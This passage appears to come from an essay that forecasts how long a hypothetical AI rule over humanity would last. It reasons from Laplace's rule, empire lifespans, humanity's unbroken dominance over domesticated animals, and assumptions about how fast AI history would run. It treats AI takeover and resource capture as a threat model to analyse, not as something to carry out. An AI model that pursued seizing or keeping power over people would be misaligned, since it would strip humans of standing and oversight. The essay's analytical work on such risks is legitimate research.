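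The truth could lie between 40 trials and one. Pollsters face a similar problem when they interview several members of the same household, whose answers tend to agree. They use

equivalent number of independent cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is 0 if the cases are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike. Putting the result into Laplace's rule is a rough shortcut, but it shows how quickly the 40 cases shrink.

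| Correlation between species (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent cases | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

How closely the species' outcomes are linked depends on how a species could recover. If horses could win their freedom by their own efforts, their failure to do so would be partly independent of the pigs' failure. But if animals can recover only when humanity collapses, every species' recovery depends on the same event. People under AI rule would face a new ruler, while all 40 species have been ruled by humans, so the record seems closer to a single trial than to 40 separate ones.

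The chance of 1 in 3 also mostly reflects the starting assumption, since Laplace's rule gives 1 in 2 before there is any evidence. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a different starting assumption that favours very high and very low rates. With that assumption, the chance is 25 per cent after one trial and 1.2 per cent after 40.

### How long empires last

Laplace's rule treats a species that people domesticated last century like one they have kept for ten thousand years. Estimates based on duration use more of the evidence, and historians have recorded how long many empires lasted.

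Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. He found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's risk of collapse in the next year doesn't depend on its age. His mean lifetime is 220 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the 41 durations, and they average 215 years, so the published figure holds up. If the risk is constant, then

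share of empires that survive *t* years = e^(−*t* ÷ 220)

For 1,000 years this gives 1.1 per cent. One of the 41 empires in the data, Elam in what is now Iran, lasted that long.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined a larger collection of 168 empires and found a somewhat higher mean lifespan of 298 years, again with a good exponential fit. That implies that 3.5 per cent of them, or about six, would last at least 1,000 years, and at least five did. The totals depend on how historians divide the past into empires. Arbesman's data has Rome lasting 400 years and Byzantium 350, whereas Ciliberti puts both at more than 1,000.

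Other researchers doubt that the risk is constant. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that the risk of collapse rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. They studied 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so the result deserves some weight. It would change forecasts for a young empire more than it would change the conclusion that few empires reach 1,000 years.

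Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, go further and propose that decline follows from growth itself. In their model an empire of size *x* changes at the rate

*r* × *x* × (1 − e^(*αt*))

where *r* sets the speed of expansion, *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), and *α* is the rate at which the burden of administration grows. Before the peak the bracket is positive and the empire expands. Afterwards it is negative, and the empire shrinks faster and faster. For the British Empire, *α* is about 7 per cent a year. The number of overseas officials in Britain's Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from about 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

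The curve fits 14 empires well, but all 14 had already fallen or lost most of their land, and the formula can only produce that ending. The researchers also smoothed away some sudden losses, such as the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822. Their model may describe how empires decline, but it can't show that every ruler must decline. AI systems that could copy a good administrator for almost nothing might not face the same growing burden.

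All these figures measure how long empires last. An empire can fall without freeing the peoples it conquered, as Spain's did in Peru, so the chance that a conquered people still lacks standing after 1,000 years must be higher than 1 per cent, though nobody has comparable data on peoples.

### Ten thousand years without a recovery

Human rule over domesticated animals has no recorded end, so there is no average lifetime to calculate. The unbroken record can still limit how high the yearly risk of an end could have been. Suppose the animals have the same chance *h* of regaining standing each year. The chance of no recovery in 10,000 years is then e^(−10,000*h*). If *h* were 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent a year, that chance would be 5 per cent. Any higher value of *h* would make the unbroken record even less likely, so statisticians call 0.0003 a 95 per cent upper bound.

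At that risk, the chance that rule survives 1,000 years is e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent. A lower risk would raise that chance, so on these assumptions it is at least 74 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for empires. Ord also derives a continuous version of Laplace's rule, which gives a best guess instead of a bound. After *T* years without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* years is about *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*). Here that is 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or 91 per cent.

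These numbers come from treating human rule over animals as one shared history, because counting each species separately would count the same ruler many times, as it would with Laplace's rule. If 40 species had each supplied a separate history of 5,000 years, the bound would fall to 0.0015 per cent a year, and the probability of survival to 1,000 years would be at least 98.5 per cent.

They also assume that the risk has stayed the same since people first kept goats in pens, which is hard to believe. A Neolithic village could lose its herd in a bad winter, whereas a modern state can replace one within years. If AI rule would resemble human rule only over the last 250 years, when people have had industrial technology, the upper bound on the risk is 1.2 per cent a year. That is more than twice the yearly risk for Arbesman's empires, so a record that short doesn't show that human rule is more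 durable than an ordinary empire.

The record is also biased because people compiled it. If another species had overthrown humanity 3,000 years ago, no human statistician would be around to include the case. Any people able to compile the record would find an unbroken run of human dominance, however risky their position had been.

Finally, the calculation uses the same yearly risk of ending for AI rule as for human rule, and no amount of data about goats can show that the two risks are equal. The data also can't show that rule is permanent. If the yearly risk were 0.0003, human control would have a 5 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, so 10,000 years without a recovery are compatible with that risk as well as with no risk at all.

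### Mixing the two classes

The forecaster who weighted the recovery rates of animals and conquered peoples can do the same with the two survival curves. With a weight *w* on animals, and the highest yearly risk that the record of domestication allows,

chance that AI rule survives *t* years = *w* × e^(−0.0003*t*) + (1 − *w*) × e^(−*t* ÷ 220)

| Weight on animals | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
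|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 25% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 48% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 71% | 59% |

Over a century, both animals and empires affect the probability, because most empires last that long too. By 1,000 years nearly all empires have ended, so the probability is close to 74 per cent of the weight the forecaster gave to animals. For a forecaster who gave animals a weight of 0.2, replacing Arbesman's mean empire lifetime of 220 years with Ciliberti's 298 raises the 1,000-year probability by only 2 percentage points.

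The weight should also change over time. Ord points out that when things with different risks start together, the fragile ones tend to fail first, leaving a growing share of durable ones. Someone who began with a weight of 0.2 on animals and found AI still in charge after 500 years should raise it to about 0.68, and after 1,000 years to about 0.95. Over those 1,000 years, the yearly chance of AI rule ending would fall from 0.37 to 0.05 per cent. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites proofs that the failure rate of such a mixture always declines, even when the rate within each class is constant. People living under AI rule would therefore have reason to become more pessimistic with each century, even if nothing about their rulers had changed.

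### If AI history runs faster

A year of AI rule might contain much more activity than a year of human history, so Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two assumptions about AI's pace. If AI moved only as fast as a biological species, its first fifty years would be nearly harmless, since humans did very little to other species in their first fifty. If the amount of computation matters instead, he estimates that AI could get through the equivalent of all human history within fifty years. Because of this weighting, his highest estimate of the share of resources AI could capture is 50 per cent within fifty years, compared with 100 per cent in the long run.

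Speed makes an early takeover more likely, but it can make permanent rule less likely. If AI history runs ten times as fast as human history, an average empire would last 22 calendar years, and 1,000 calendar years would be equivalent to 10,000. Even with a weight of 0.8 on animals, the chance that AI rule survives 1,000 years then falls from 59 to 4 per cent at the upper-bound risk. With Ord's best guess for the animals in place of the upper bound, it falls from 73 to 40 per cent. An assumption about speed can therefore change the forecast as much as the choice between animals and empires.

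However, only some causes of an empire's fall would speed up under AI rule. Rival AI systems might fight and replace one another within weeks, but their human subjects would still need twenty years to raise a new generation. The faster timescale therefore applies if AI rule ends because the rulers destroy themselves, while ordinary calendar time applies if it ends because people learn enough to resist.
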